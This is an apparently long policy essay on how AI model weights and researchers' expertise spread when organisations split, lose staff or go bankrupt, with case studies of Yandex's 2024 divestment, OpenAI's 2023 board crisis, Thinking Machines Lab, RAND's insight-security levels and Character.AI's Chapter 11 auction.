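Even building a successor model may get easier. Lynn Eden, who introduced the 2016 discussion, asked whether Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument would still hold if new laboratory tools made difficult work easier. A stolen model that could do AI research would be such a tool.

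## The break-up of Yandex after 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 forced Yandex, Russia's leading search company, to divide its engineers, code and chips between two owners. At the time, Yandex had a Dutch parent company, many foreign shareholders and a workforce mostly in Russia. Agreeing on the division and carrying it out took almost two and a half years.

### A Dutch company run from Moscow

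Arkady Volozh co-founded Yandex in 1997. It expanded from search into taxis, food delivery and shopping, and a Reuters story in Daily Sabah (2024) described it as one of the few Russian companies that could have become global businesses. The parent, Yandex N.V., was headquartered in Amsterdam and had been listed on Nasdaq since 2011, but managers in Moscow ran the main businesses. Yandex's *Shareholder Circular* (2024), which the board issued before the shareholder vote on the break-up, reports that the group had over 26,000 employees and more than 200 subsidiaries.

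Yandex trained its own language models. Three supercomputers in its Russian data centres entered the Top500 list of the world's fastest machines in November 2021, and the company also had a data centre in Finland. In June 2022, four months into the war, Yandex published the weights of YaLM, a model with 100 billion parameters, which made that model available outside Russia.

The Russian government had worried about foreign influence over Yandex long before the invasion. To reassure it, the company set up a foundation in 2019 whose special share let it veto the sale of major businesses. The foundation also chose two directors, who sat on a committee that could stop the company from disposing of important Russian intellectual property or giving foreigners direct access to Russian users' data. So when the war began, Yandex already had a procedure for deciding whether code and data could leave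 the country.

### From the trading halt to the sale

Nasdaq halted trading in Yandex shares on 28 February 2022, four days after the invasion. Neither the United States nor the European Union sanctioned the company, but its auditor quit, and some law firms, accountants and suppliers stopped working with it. The EU did sanction Volozh, who had earlier moved to Israel. He resigned as chief executive in 2022 and later called the invasion "barbaric", according to Value The Markets' *Tech company Yandex is selling Russian operations for $5 billion*.

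Employees were leaving Russia too. Many of those who ended up in the Dutch half of the company had moved since the invasion, and it had offices in places such as Amsterdam, Israel, Serbia and the United Arab Emirates. About 100,000 IT specialists left Russia in 2022, roughly a tenth of the industry's workforce, according to the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev. He said most of them still worked for Russian companies from abroad.

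The network scientist Johannes Wachs measured that exodus using the profiles of active Russian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub. By November 2022, 11.1 percent of them listed a new country, compared with 2.8 percent of programmers from similar countries in the region. Another 13.2 percent had hidden their location, so the true share who left was probably higher. Those who left had been more active than those who stayed, as was also true of the scientists who emigrated in the 1990s.

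In the second half of 2022, the board of Yandex considered moving the parent company to Russia, listing the shares in a friendlier country and handing control to local managers. It then looked for a buyer for a controlling stake, and in September 2023 it decided to sell the Russian business outright.

The sale needed the unanimous approval of a commission with one member each from the president's administration, the economy ministry, the finance ministry and the central bank. It also needed the president's personal consent, because the group owned a bank. The commission's guidelines required a price no higher than half the appraised value and called for targets that the buyer or the business would have to meet, such as keeping the business's technical resources and employees. Russia was using the approval process to contain expertise, although its aim was to keep a useful company running.

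The Dutch parent had good reason to accept a poor price. In 2023 Russia took control of the local businesses of Danone and Carlsberg while both companies were trying to sell them.

On 4 February 2024 Yandex signed an agreement to sell its Russian business for 475 billion roubles, about $5.2 billion. The stock market valued the whole group at about $10.2 billion. The buyers would pay the equivalent of at least 230 billion roubles in cash, in Chinese yuan and outside Russia, and could pay much of the rest in Yandex N.V. shares. Senior managers of the Russian business held 35 percent of the fund that was buying it, a fund owned by the oil company Lukoil held 15 percent, and three businessmen held the other half. If an investor came under Western sanctions before the first closing, the buyers had to replace that investor's money.

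Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov welcomed the deal and noted that the Russian managers would be the main owners. The sale was complete by July 2024. Morgan Lewis, the law firm that advised the parent company, called the sale the largest Western exit from Russia to date (*YNV Announces Completion of the Divestment of its Russia-Based Businesses*, 2024).

### Who kept what

The Russian business took about 95 percent of the group's assets and employees, and more than 95 percent of its revenue. The Dutch parent kept four young businesses and later renamed itself Nebius Group, after the one that rented out computing power for AI. Most of the table comes from the circular, but the entries for trained models, user data and Russian chips are inferences from its terms.

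| | Yandex in Russia | Nebius |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 25,000 | About 1,300 |
| Source code and other intellectual property | Everything the Russian businesses had created | Temporary licences, which ran out during 2024 |
| Trained models | Those the Russian businesses had built | None for the long term, apart from published ones |
| Data | Records of Russian users | Toloka, a business that labels and produces training data |
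| Chips | Those in the Russian data centres | 2,800 AI chips in Finland at the end of 2023 |
| Data centres | The Russian sites | The Finnish site, with room for up to 15,000 AI chips |
| Name | Yandex | A new one |

The Finnish site included some of Nvidia's H100s and a supercomputer that ranked 16th in the world. Its 2,800 chips were far too few to train a frontier model.

The division separated the models from some of the people who had made them. The Nebius cloud business had more than 400 specialists, including engineers who had built language models that by then served over 50 million users. These engineers kept what they had learned from making the models, although the files stayed in Russia. Yandex told shareholders that the "core intellectual property asset" of the Dutch half was its 1,300 people, and warned that it might have to spend heavily to replace the technology it was giving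 up.

The Dutch half also agreed that for five years it would not compete with the main Russian businesses anywhere in the world or, with some exceptions, hire their staff. These terms slow any further movement of know-how between the two companies, but they bind only Nebius, so they don't stop an engineer in Moscow from leaving for Google or a start-up in Belgrade.

### Both halves in 2026

Nebius has grown rapidly, with Volozh back as chief executive. By late 2025 it had a contract with Microsoft worth $17.4 billion to $19.4 billion, according to Converge Digest's *Nebius Builds Momentum with $17–19B Microsoft Deal and $3B Meta Contract* (2025). A later agreement with Meta, worth up to $27 billion over five years, helped bring the total value of Nebius's long-term contracts above $45 billion, as S&P Global (2026) reported in June. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $981 million, nearly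 seven times that of a year earlier, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius revenue jumps 571 percent to USD 981 million in Q3* (2026).

Yicai's *Nebius第三季度营收9.81亿美元，同比增长571%* (2026) reported that the company expected to invest about $27 billion in 2026, five times the price of the entire Russian business. The 2,800 chips in Finland were therefore a small part of the separation's effect on compute. The larger effect was that a company without Russian ties could raise money in New York and keep buying chips.

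Yandex still trains models. CNews' *«Яндекс» выпустил мощный суверенный ИИ, хорошо справляющийся с вопросами на русском языке* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company presented Alice AI Foundation LLM, which it says it built from scratch without foreign components. That claim can hardly cover the chips used to train it, since Russia makes none of this class. The model has 80 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time, so it needs less computing power to run. Sputnik's *俄Yandex互联网公司开发出大语言模型Alice AI Foundation LLM* (2026) reports that Yandex trained it on 18 trillion tokens and lets anyone run and retrain it, even commercially.

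Those figures allow a rough estimate of the effort. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token:

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 3 × 10²³ operations

A thousand H100s could do that much computation in about ten days, not counting experiments and failed runs. OpenAI used about the same amount to train GPT-3 in 2020. Methods have improved so much since then that Yandex's model should be far better than GPT-3, but nobody trains a frontier model with so little compute.

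The model shows that Yandex kept enough skilled people to train one from scratch. It is unclear how much better Yandex would have done with the engineers who left, because Western export controls, which make it harder for Russian companies to get chips, may also have limited it.

### Scientists in wartime Ukraine

Ukraine's scientists had to cope with the war itself, and their government barred men aged 18 to 60 from leaving the country. This was a far broader measure than China's later exit ban on the founders of one AI company. *War and Science in Ukraine* (Ganguli and Waldinger, 2023) reports that the number of papers from the country's top 100 universities fell about 10 percent, from 8,709 in 2021 to 7,857 in 2022. The war had damaged 22 of the universities, and five had relocated.

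The two economists then looked up 535 of the most prolific scientists at these universities and found that 29 of them (5.4 percent) had published with a foreign address since the invasion. Surveys suggest a much larger exodus. De Rassenfosse, Murovana and Uhlbach questioned more than 2,500 scientists for *The effects of war on Ukrainian research* and estimated that about 18.5 percent had fled by the autumn of 2022, including some of the most active researchers.

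The gap has several likely causes. A scientist who moves to Munich may take a year or more to publish from there, and many scientists kept their Ukrainian posts while abroad and continued to sign papers with their old address. But people who answer a survey may not be typical. Ganguli and Waldinger do not choose between the estimates, and the true figure may well lie between them. The scientists who kept their posts are the most relevant to containment, because they took their expertise out of the country without leaving their employer. Shadayev described much the same arrangement among Russian programmers.

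Ganguli and Waldinger conclude that a country can recover from losing laboratories more easily than from losing scientists. The historical evidence is good. German and Austrian universities that lost more Jewish scientists to Nazi persecution had not recovered half a century later. The evidence from Ukraine is weaker because it covers less than a year of war, and many papers published in 2022 must have reported work from before the invasion.

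Nebius seems to fit their conclusion, because it started again with 1,300 people and almost none of the old company's code. But it also had cash from the sale, a working data centre and customers who badly needed chips, and it sells computing capacity rather than models. A group of refugee engineers without those advantages might have made little progress.

### What the contract could divide

The agreement worked well for anything with a single location or a legal title, such as the building in Finland or the Yandex name. But with code, as with model weights, either side may keep a copy. The Dutch parent planned to have a Big Four accounting firm confirm that the two companies' technology was fully separate, but auditors can find shared servers more easily than private copies.

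A stray copy of the code probably mattered little, because Nebius had its own reasons to get rid of Russian code. Nasdaq had agreed to keep Nebius's shares listed only if the sale went through, and customers such as Microsoft would not have wanted a supplier that still depended on software from Moscow. By contrast, both sides would have wanted to keep a copy of a frontier model's weights.

The case was also much milder than a collapse. Yandex earned money throughout, so it could pay its engineers and run its servers while the lawyers negotiated. Russia had a government that could approve or block a sale, and the buyers could offer $5.2 billion in cash and shares. If the company had stopped paying wages in March 2022, many more of its best people would have taken other jobs before anyone drafted a contract. If the state had broken down, the Dutch parent would have had no commission to approve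 the sale and no reliable way to enforce an agreement.

Even so, the separation was far too slow to contain a model. OpenAI released ChatGPT while the board was still looking for a buyer, and whatever unpublished language models Yandex had in February 2022 were worth little by July 2024. Two owners of a frontier model could settle much faster by each taking a copy, which is roughly what the temporary licences let Nebius do with Yandex's technology for part of 2024. That might satisfy both owners, but two organisations would then have the weights, and either could lose them.

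## AI labs that lose their staff: OpenAI and Thinking Machines

Yandex kept paying its engineers during the two and a half years it took to split the company. OpenAI came close to a much faster break-up in November 2023. It had money, customers and working servers, but within four days nearly all its employees were threatening to leave.

Much of what is known about those days comes from testimony in the spring of 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. The witnesses were recalling events from more than two years earlier, and most of them had a stake in the verdict.

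### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the company, so it didn't need the investors' consent. Helen Toner, a director, later testified that the cause was a pattern of behaviour concerning Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight rather than any single incident, according to Fortune (2026). Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and also a director, had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Greg Brockman, the president, quit in protest, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

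By Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers were drawing up papers for a new company to employ whoever left OpenAI, according to Luciano-Adams's (2026) courtroom report, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. Microsoft had put $13 billion into the partnership. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that hiring Altman, his managers and many of the staff on matching terms could have cost nearly $25 billion, according to The American Bazaar. That would have been about $32 million each if all 770 employees had come.

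On Sunday talks about Altman's return failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.

On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported. OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. About 500 people had signed at first and more than 700 by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. By the end of the day 747 of 770 employees, or 97 percent, had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever also signed, and testified that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

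The three other directors held out into Tuesday. Late that night they agreed to take Altman back, and most of the people who had dismissed him left the board.

Nobody can be sure how many of the 747 would have left. Signing was easy, and many employees were waiting to sell shares in a deal that reportedly valued OpenAI at $86 billion, so they had good reason to prefer saving the company to leaving it. But Toner, who faced the threat as a board member, testified that Microsoft's offer "significantly increased the credibility" of it. Without a rich employer ready to hire everyone at once, the staff would have had to find jobs one by one, and the board could have waited to see who left.

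### Who would have controlled the weights

If the staff had left, OpenAI would still have owned its models, but only three directors and 23 employees would have remained. No public record shows whether any of those employees knew how to guard the weights.

In practice Microsoft would have been in control. It already sold access to OpenAI's models, which it ran in its own data centres. In an interview during the crisis, Nadella said customers had nothing to fear if OpenAI disappeared, because Microsoft had all the rights it needed to continue alone. "We have the compute, we have the data, we have everything," he said, according to Windows Central.

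Nadella was trying to calm customers when he said this, and his testimony in 2026 was less confident. He told the court that Microsoft had been outsourcing much of its core development and "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", according to GeekWire. The two statements are compatible, because a licence and a data centre were enough to keep GPT-4 running, but building its successor required the people who had trained it. That would explain why Microsoft was prepared to pay so much for them.

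A walkout to Microsoft would therefore have been a mild failure of containment, because the weights would have stayed on the same servers and the experts would have joined a company that already had a right to use their work. The directors would have lost the most, since they would have owned weights they could hardly run without Microsoft's chips and had no say over the team building the next model.

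Other outcomes would have spread the expertise further. Courthouse News reported that Nadella wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from founding a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, and worried about recruiters hiring away the staff. Sutskever said in a deposition that Anthropic initially expressed "excitement" about a merger with OpenAI after the firing, according to Drew, in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. A merger would have given a direct competitor lawful control of the weights, even if every employee had resigned in protest.

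Microsoft's position has changed since then. Under the revised partnership terms that OpenAI published, Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Its rights to confidential research methods end in 2030, or earlier if a panel of experts confirms that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence. OpenAI counts models meant only for internal use as research, so Microsoft could lose its rights to OpenAI's strongest models first if OpenAI keeps them in-house. The licence is also no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may now sell its products through any cloud. In another crisis, more than one cloud provider might therefore have the weights on its machines.

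### Thinking Machines Lab

Murati left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Thinking Machines Lab the following year. Several of her co-founders, including John Schulman, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Lilian Weng, had helped train OpenAI's models. They could not lawfully take any weights, but investors paid for their expertise. In July 2025 the company raised about $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, the largest first funding round Silicon Valley had seen, according to *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026).

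Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, reportedly offered about $1 billion for Thinking Machines. When Murati refused, Meta tried to hire her staff. They all turned Meta down at first, according to Contrary Research, but co-founder Andrew Tulloch accepted in October 2025. The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) cites reports that his package was worth $1.5 billion over six years.

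In January 2026 Zoph, Metz and a colleague, Sam Schoenholz, went back to OpenAI together. Murati reportedly told staff that she had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct". OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, replied that she did not share those concerns and that the hiring had been under way for several weeks. Metz and Schoenholz were to report to Zoph, so OpenAI had acquired a small working team. Under the test of person, team or organisation, that team should carry more knowledge than three strangers would. By April, five of the founding group were at Meta, three at OpenAI and one at xAI, according to The Next Web. Weng left in the summer, saying that being a co-founder was affecting her health, and reportedly rejoined OpenAI as well.

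A former OpenAI researcher who knew people at the company told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had more to do with money than anything else. Shares in a young company are riskier pay than shares in Google or Meta, which employees can sometimes sell within months. Kahn and Goldman also point to difficulty getting enough chips and frustration over unclear product plans.

The company survived. In July 2026 it released its first model of its own, Inkling, which it had trained from scratch, and published the weights. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) gives the size as 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active at a time, and the training data as 45 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb as for Yandex's model, the training took:

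6 × (41 × 10⁹) × (45 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations

That is more than thirty times what Yandex used. Thinking Machines concedes that Inkling is not the best model available, according to Constantin's *Thinking Machines Inkling* (2026).

A lab can evidently lose most of its founding group and still train a large model, at least if it keeps its money and some senior people. Schulman stayed as chief scientist, and Soumith Chintala, who created the widely used AI software PyTorch, had come from Meta to be chief technology officer. Published work also helped the company a good deal. Inkling uses the architecture of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, and its later training drew on data generated by another, Kimi K2.5, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Gazeta Shqip's *Mira Murati rikthehet fuqishëm, modeli i saj i parë sfidon*. Some of the people who left may also have done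 much of the groundwork.

### Hiring the leaders and licensing the rest

Large companies have also hired key staff from start-ups under agreements with the start-ups themselves. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and most of the staff of his company, Inflection AI, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Inflection kept its chatbot and its weights but few of the people who had made them, and turned to selling software to businesses. That August Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and rehire its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, along with some of its researchers. Most employees stayed, but Character.AI came to rely more on other developers' models.

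In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49 percent non-voting stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run Meta's AI division. Scale kept operating, but OpenAI soon wound down its work with the company.

These deals suit investors, who get paid, and the leaders, who get large budgets, but they are less good for containment. After a licensing deal, the buyer can use the models, while the lab still holds the originals and has just lost many of the people best able to protect them. This hardly mattered for Inflection, because its models were soon outdated, but it would matter more for a lab whose unreleased models were ahead of everyone else's.

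### Why insights are harder to guard than weights

In each of these cases, the employees took their knowledge of the lab's methods with them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, writing for RAND, explain why this is so hard to prevent. A lab can keep weights on a few servers and forbid copies on laptops, but it can't confine an insight this way, because researchers have to discuss it, write it into code and put it on slides in order to use it. The most valuable insights can also be brief. The experts RAND consulted thought that an overheard phone call could have given away the attention mechanism, the idea behind nearly all current language models.

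An insight can also be worth more than a stolen model, because a lab with chips, data and engineers can apply it to every model it trains afterwards. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months.

The RAND team lists 44 ways to obtain insights, including recruiting former employees, which the experts rated feasible even for amateurs. Many departing employees may not realise that something they know is secret, so even an honest one can reveal it in a job interview.

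RAND's main remedy is to divide knowledge among staff so that few people know everything. The report illustrates this with an invented researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data. Another team has a secret recipe that saves a great deal of computing power, and she needs to know how well it works with different kinds of data. RAND's security levels for insights, ISL1 to ISL5, build on its levels for model weights.

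| Level | How Dr Chen gets her answer | What an intruder in her account could reach |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | A colleague pastes the recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read | The recipe |
| ISL1 | She opens the other team's files herself | Every team's recipes |
| ISL2 | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary | The summary and her own team's work |
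| ISL3 | A cleared researcher writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and software logs the transfer | The same, but requests to many teams set off an alarm |
| ISL4 | Two people approve the transfer, and her copy carries a hidden mark | The same, but any leaked copy leads back to her |
| ISL5 | An administrator passes her request to a separate building, and two people bring the answer on a drive | Nothing from the other team's systems |

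The first two levels add little burden, and RAND thinks many labs already meet them. The rules begin to slow the work at ISL3. ISL4 adds limits on foreign travel, reviews of social media posts and a duty to report relationships. At ISL5, nobody may work remotely on protected insights or belong to two of the most secret groups at once, and some staff might have to live on site. RAND calls the ban on belonging to two groups particularly hard for AI research, which often advances when someone combines ideas from different areas.

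The report doesn't estimate how much research a lab would lose. Its experts agreed that strong protection was necessary and expensive, but disagreed about whether it was worth the expense. Only one of the 20 people consulted was an expert in AI research, so the people who would have to work under these rules were barely represented.

Dividing knowledge works best against one dishonest employee or one stolen password. It does much less if the staff leave together, as OpenAI's nearly did. Dr Chen and the people who wrote the recipe would be working together again at Microsoft, with nobody left at the old lab to log their conversations. Dividing knowledge could also hurt whoever took over the old lab, because no remaining employee would understand the whole system. But if the staff scattered among many companies, each new employer would get only a fragment of the knowledge.

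### Two and a half months

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who works outside the big labs, doubts that their secrets are very valuable. In the first half of 2026, he estimated that full access to one lab's private information would help him about as much as seeing everything semi-public about AI, including rumours, two and a half months early. The lab employees he asked gave a similar median answer. He considered technical methods the least important part of the labs' inside knowledge, partly because open-weight models stayed close behind the leaders despite using less computing power.

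RAND's figures indicate roughly how much such a lead is worth. If better methods make a given amount of computing three times as effective each year, two and a half months of progress makes it about 1.26 times as effective (3^(2.5/12)). A competitor that learned everything would need about a fifth less computing power to reach the same result. That is worth a lot of money to a company spending billions on chips, but it would not turn a minor lab into a leading one.

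RAND warns that theft could save an adversary years, which seems to contradict this. The difference depends partly on who receives the secrets. A lab that is four months behind can't gain much more than four months. A country that is years behind could gain years, but it could also get most of that benefit from published papers and open-weight models.

Shlegeris's figure of two and a half months probably understates what a departing employee is worth to a competitor. He was asking what would help him make AI safer, not build a model, and he was imagining someone who reads a lab's documents. An engineer who has run the experiments knows which details matter and which promising ideas failed. Shlegeris expected the advantage to grow if AI systems began to speed up a lab's own research and the lab felt less pressure to release them. His figure may already be too low, given the models that OpenAI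 and Anthropic were holding back by November 2026.

### Pay and the right to leave

Competitors behave as if the staff were valuable. Altman has acknowledged offers of signing bonuses of up to $100 million for leading researchers. The Next Web reports that 67 percent of researchers stay at OpenAI and 78 percent at Google DeepMind, though it doesn't give the period. In the summer of 2026 Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, two years after Google had paid heavily to rehire him, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. Several of Meta's expensive recruits had also left soon after joining.

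Money is only part of the reason. Researchers told Axios that they also cared a great deal about access to computing power and the freedom to choose their own approach. Some thought they had only a few years to earn such sums before AI systems took over much of their work.

Employers have few legal ways to stop staff from leaving for a competitor. A non-compete clause forbids an employee to join a competitor for some time after leaving, but California, home to most of the big American labs, has refused to enforce nearly all such clauses since 1872. Trade-secret law still applies there, but it is better at stopping people from taking documents than from using what they remember. Apple is suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple staff, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from job applicants.

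English courts will enforce a reasonable non-compete. DeepMind, which is based in London, has used clauses of six to twelve months and paid full salary throughout. Open-weight models have recently caught up in less time than that, so many of an employee's secrets would be out of date by the time they started their next job. Non-competes like these probably contain expertise better than any other method labs already use. But they depend on the employer staying solvent, because under English law an employer that stops paying wages breaks the contract, which normally frees the employee from the clause.

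### Where the staff of a failed lab would go

If one American lab failed, most of its well-known researchers would probably join another within days or weeks. Microsoft had its paperwork ready in about 24 hours, and the nine Thinking Machines founders whom The Next Web traced each joined one of three American companies. Kahn and Goldman note that Chinese labs don't compete for the same pool of people. The knowledge would spread mainly among companies that already have most of it.

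Less prominent staff, such as security engineers and data-centre specialists, are easier to overlook. They don't get offers worth $100 million, but some of them know where the copies of the weights are. Foreign employees on H-1B work visas usually have 60 days after losing their jobs to find another sponsor or leave the country. A few of these people might well end up with employers the US government would not want them to work for.

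Several labs could also fail together. Axios describes the labs as one tightly connected system, whose members invest in each other, buy each other's services and rent from the same cloud companies. A financial crash, or a war that cut off the supply of chips, could hurt all of them in the same month. No company could then offer to hire a failing lab's staff, as Microsoft did for OpenAI's in 2023, and pay would fall steeply.

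Even then AI researchers would be better off than Soviet physicists were in 1992, because banks, universities and ordinary software companies would still hire many of them. Most would probably leave the field, as most Soviet weapons scientists did. Paying researchers to stay idle would cost less than it does today, when a retention fund has to compete with Meta and a government might be tempted to try an exit ban instead. Those who care most about the work would be the hardest to keep. If the only large clusters still running were in China or the Gulf, someone determined to train the next model would have to go there, and a salary for staying at home would not provide the chips they need. A public laboratory with its own computing power might keep more of them.

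## An AI developer in bankruptcy: who gets the weights and the chips

OpenAI and Thinking Machines could still pay their bills when their staff left or threatened to leave. A lab that can't pay has much less control over its models, because its creditors can press for a sale. In the United States, the sale would probably take place under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code, which lets a company keep operating under a court's supervision while it reorganises or sells itself.

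No frontier lab has gone bankrupt. The closest case is Character.AI, the chatbot company whose founders Google rehired in 2024. It filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and put its trained models up for auction with the rest of the business.

### Character.AI's auction

Character.AI owed more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. It blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities" in a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Several families had sued, claiming that their teenage children harmed themselves or died by suicide after using the platform, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

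Disney offered $20 million for some legal claims and a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology. On 14 November, Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bidder, or stalking horse, for the rest, including the app, the brand and the models. Its $10 million offer set a price for others to beat. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, found from Delaware's company register that the bidder was one day old. Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, the judge would approve the opening bid only if Character.AI named the backer, which turned out to be the New York investment firm Octave Advisors.

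Smirks and Pangs won Character.ai's bankruptcy auction on 1 December. The bid was worth more than $32 million, according to the company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Of that, $24.7 million was in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). As of 5 December, the sale still needed court approval at a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

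The winning bid is about 1 percent of the $2.7 billion that Google reportedly paid for its deal with the company in 2024. The bid doesn't price the models separately, but they were probably a small part of the total, since the company had come to rely on other developers' models.

Most of the opposition came from state attorneys general, 42 of whom tried to stop the company from selling users' private chats. In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia had set nine conditions for any buyer. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the standard contract Character.AI offered bidders contained none of these conditions. The states did get something, because the final deal excludes the accounts of users under 18.

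Under bankruptcy law, a bankrupt company can't freely sell personal data in breach of its own privacy policy, and the court may appoint an ombudsman to report on the risks. The law provides no such ombudsman for model weights.

The signed contract also shows what a buyer of weights might ask for. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that Character.AI's promises about consent and age checks lapse at closing, and that the court order may not impose any duties the buyer has not accepted. On terms like these, the buyer of a frontier model would have no duty under the sale to guard it.

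As late as June 2026, Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) found virtually no cases that showed how courts would treat AI assets. The software company Builder.ai failed in 2025, but that case was mostly about alleged fraud.

### What a bankrupt lab owns

When a company files for bankruptcy, everything it owns becomes part of an estate. A frontier lab's estate would include its weights, but the lab's legal claim to them is unusual. Copyright protects human authorship, and the numbers in a weights file come from a training process. A patent would require the lab to publish its invention. Labs therefore mostly rely on trade-secret law, according to Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*.

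A trade secret is protected only while its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. Baker Donelson warns that companies in distress may struggle to show they took such measures, because they have often cut security staff and spending. A lab that dismissed its security team would therefore risk both theft of the weights and the loss of trade secret protection for them. Until the weights are auctioned, creditors and the public have much the same interest in preventing anyone else from getting a copy.

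Most legal writing on AI bankruptcies deals with companies that build on someone else's model. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, by Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, deliberately excludes companies that develop and provide their own. Such a lab's bankruptcy is simpler in one way, because the lab doesn't depend on another developer's licence, but it probably depends on licences for training data. A company generally can't transfer a non-exclusive copyright licence without the copyright owner's consent. In Delaware and California, the most likely places for a big lab to file, it may need that consent even to keep the licence for its own use.

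Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* calls it an open question whether a model becomes unlawful to use if the lab loses the licence for data it was trained on. It adds that a buyer could face its own copyright claims for using a model trained on unlicensed work. A careful American company would bid less because of that risk. A buyer who did not expect to answer to American courts would have no reason to lower its bid, and so might win the sale.

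A company that licensed the weights from the lab can usually keep using them even after the estate cancels the contract or sells the model. If OpenAI failed, Microsoft could probably keep using its models until 2032, as their agreement provides. Whoever bought the weights at auction would then own them but would not be the only one to have them.

The estate would also own the lab's internal messages and code repositories. Spencer Fane advises bankruptcy professionals to look for these archives, because AI developers will pay for human-written text to train on. Its examples include years of technical discussion among experts and records of how engineers reasoned through decisions. At a frontier lab, those files would contain many of the algorithmic insights that RAND wants to keep even from the lab's own staff. A trustee following this advice could sell the files as training data without knowing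 their value to a competitor.

### Eighty days in Chapter 11

Suppose an invented lab called Halden sells three models and has a much better one that it has not released. It rents most of its chips for $1 billion a month and owns one cluster, which it bought with a $10 billion loan. Its bankruptcy case follows the same timetable as Character.AI's. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), which Character.AI published for bidders, sets the auction for 50 days after the filing. The company expected to close the sale about 30 days after the auction.

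| Stage | Day | Who controls the weights | Who pays for their security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | −30 | Halden's managers | Halden, from its last cash |
| Filing | 0 | The same managers, under the court | The estate, if its lenders release the cash |
| Emergency loan | 1 to 25 | The managers, within the new lender's budget | The new lender |
| Staff departures | Throughout | Whoever still has the keys | The new lender |
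| Auction | 50 | The managers, while bidders inspect | The new lender |
| Closing | 80 | The buyer, and anyone else with a copy | The buyer, for its own copy only |

**Default.** Halden misses a payment to its cloud provider, which can now threaten to suspend service. Managers look for savings and may cut the security team because it brings in no revenue. This may be the most dangerous month for the weights, because no court is involved yet and few outsiders know how bad Halden's finances are. A rival might offer cash for a look at the unreleased model.

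**Filing.** A bankruptcy petition immediately triggers the automatic stay, which stops creditors from collecting old debts or seizing property. The cloud provider can't cut Halden off over last month's bill, but Halden must pay for what it uses after the filing. Halden's managers normally stay in charge, but they have to run the company for its creditors and give the court a list of assets. The judge can keep trade secrets out of the public file, but somebody has to tell the judge that the unreleased model exists and why it matters.

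Halden can't spend cash that it has pledged to existing lenders unless they or the judge agree, so it needs an emergency loan within days. In return, the new lender is repaid before most other creditors and can set a detailed budget for Halden. Chafetz and colleagues expect AI companies to struggle to get such loans if nobody can say for certain what the companies own.

A security team of 80 people, each costing $600,000 a year, would cost Halden $4 million a month, or 0.4 percent of what it pays for compute. If nobody will lend enough to keep the products running, Halden could shut them down, move the weights into encrypted offline storage and guard them for the full 80 days for about $11 million. That would be safer, but customers would leave and the models would lose value every week, so creditors would probably oppose it.

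The lender's conditions matter a good deal. When General Motors went bankrupt in 2009, the American and Canadian governments lent it about $33 billion and largely decided what happened to it. A government that lent to Halden could make the security of its weights a condition of the loan, whereas a hedge fund would have less reason to.

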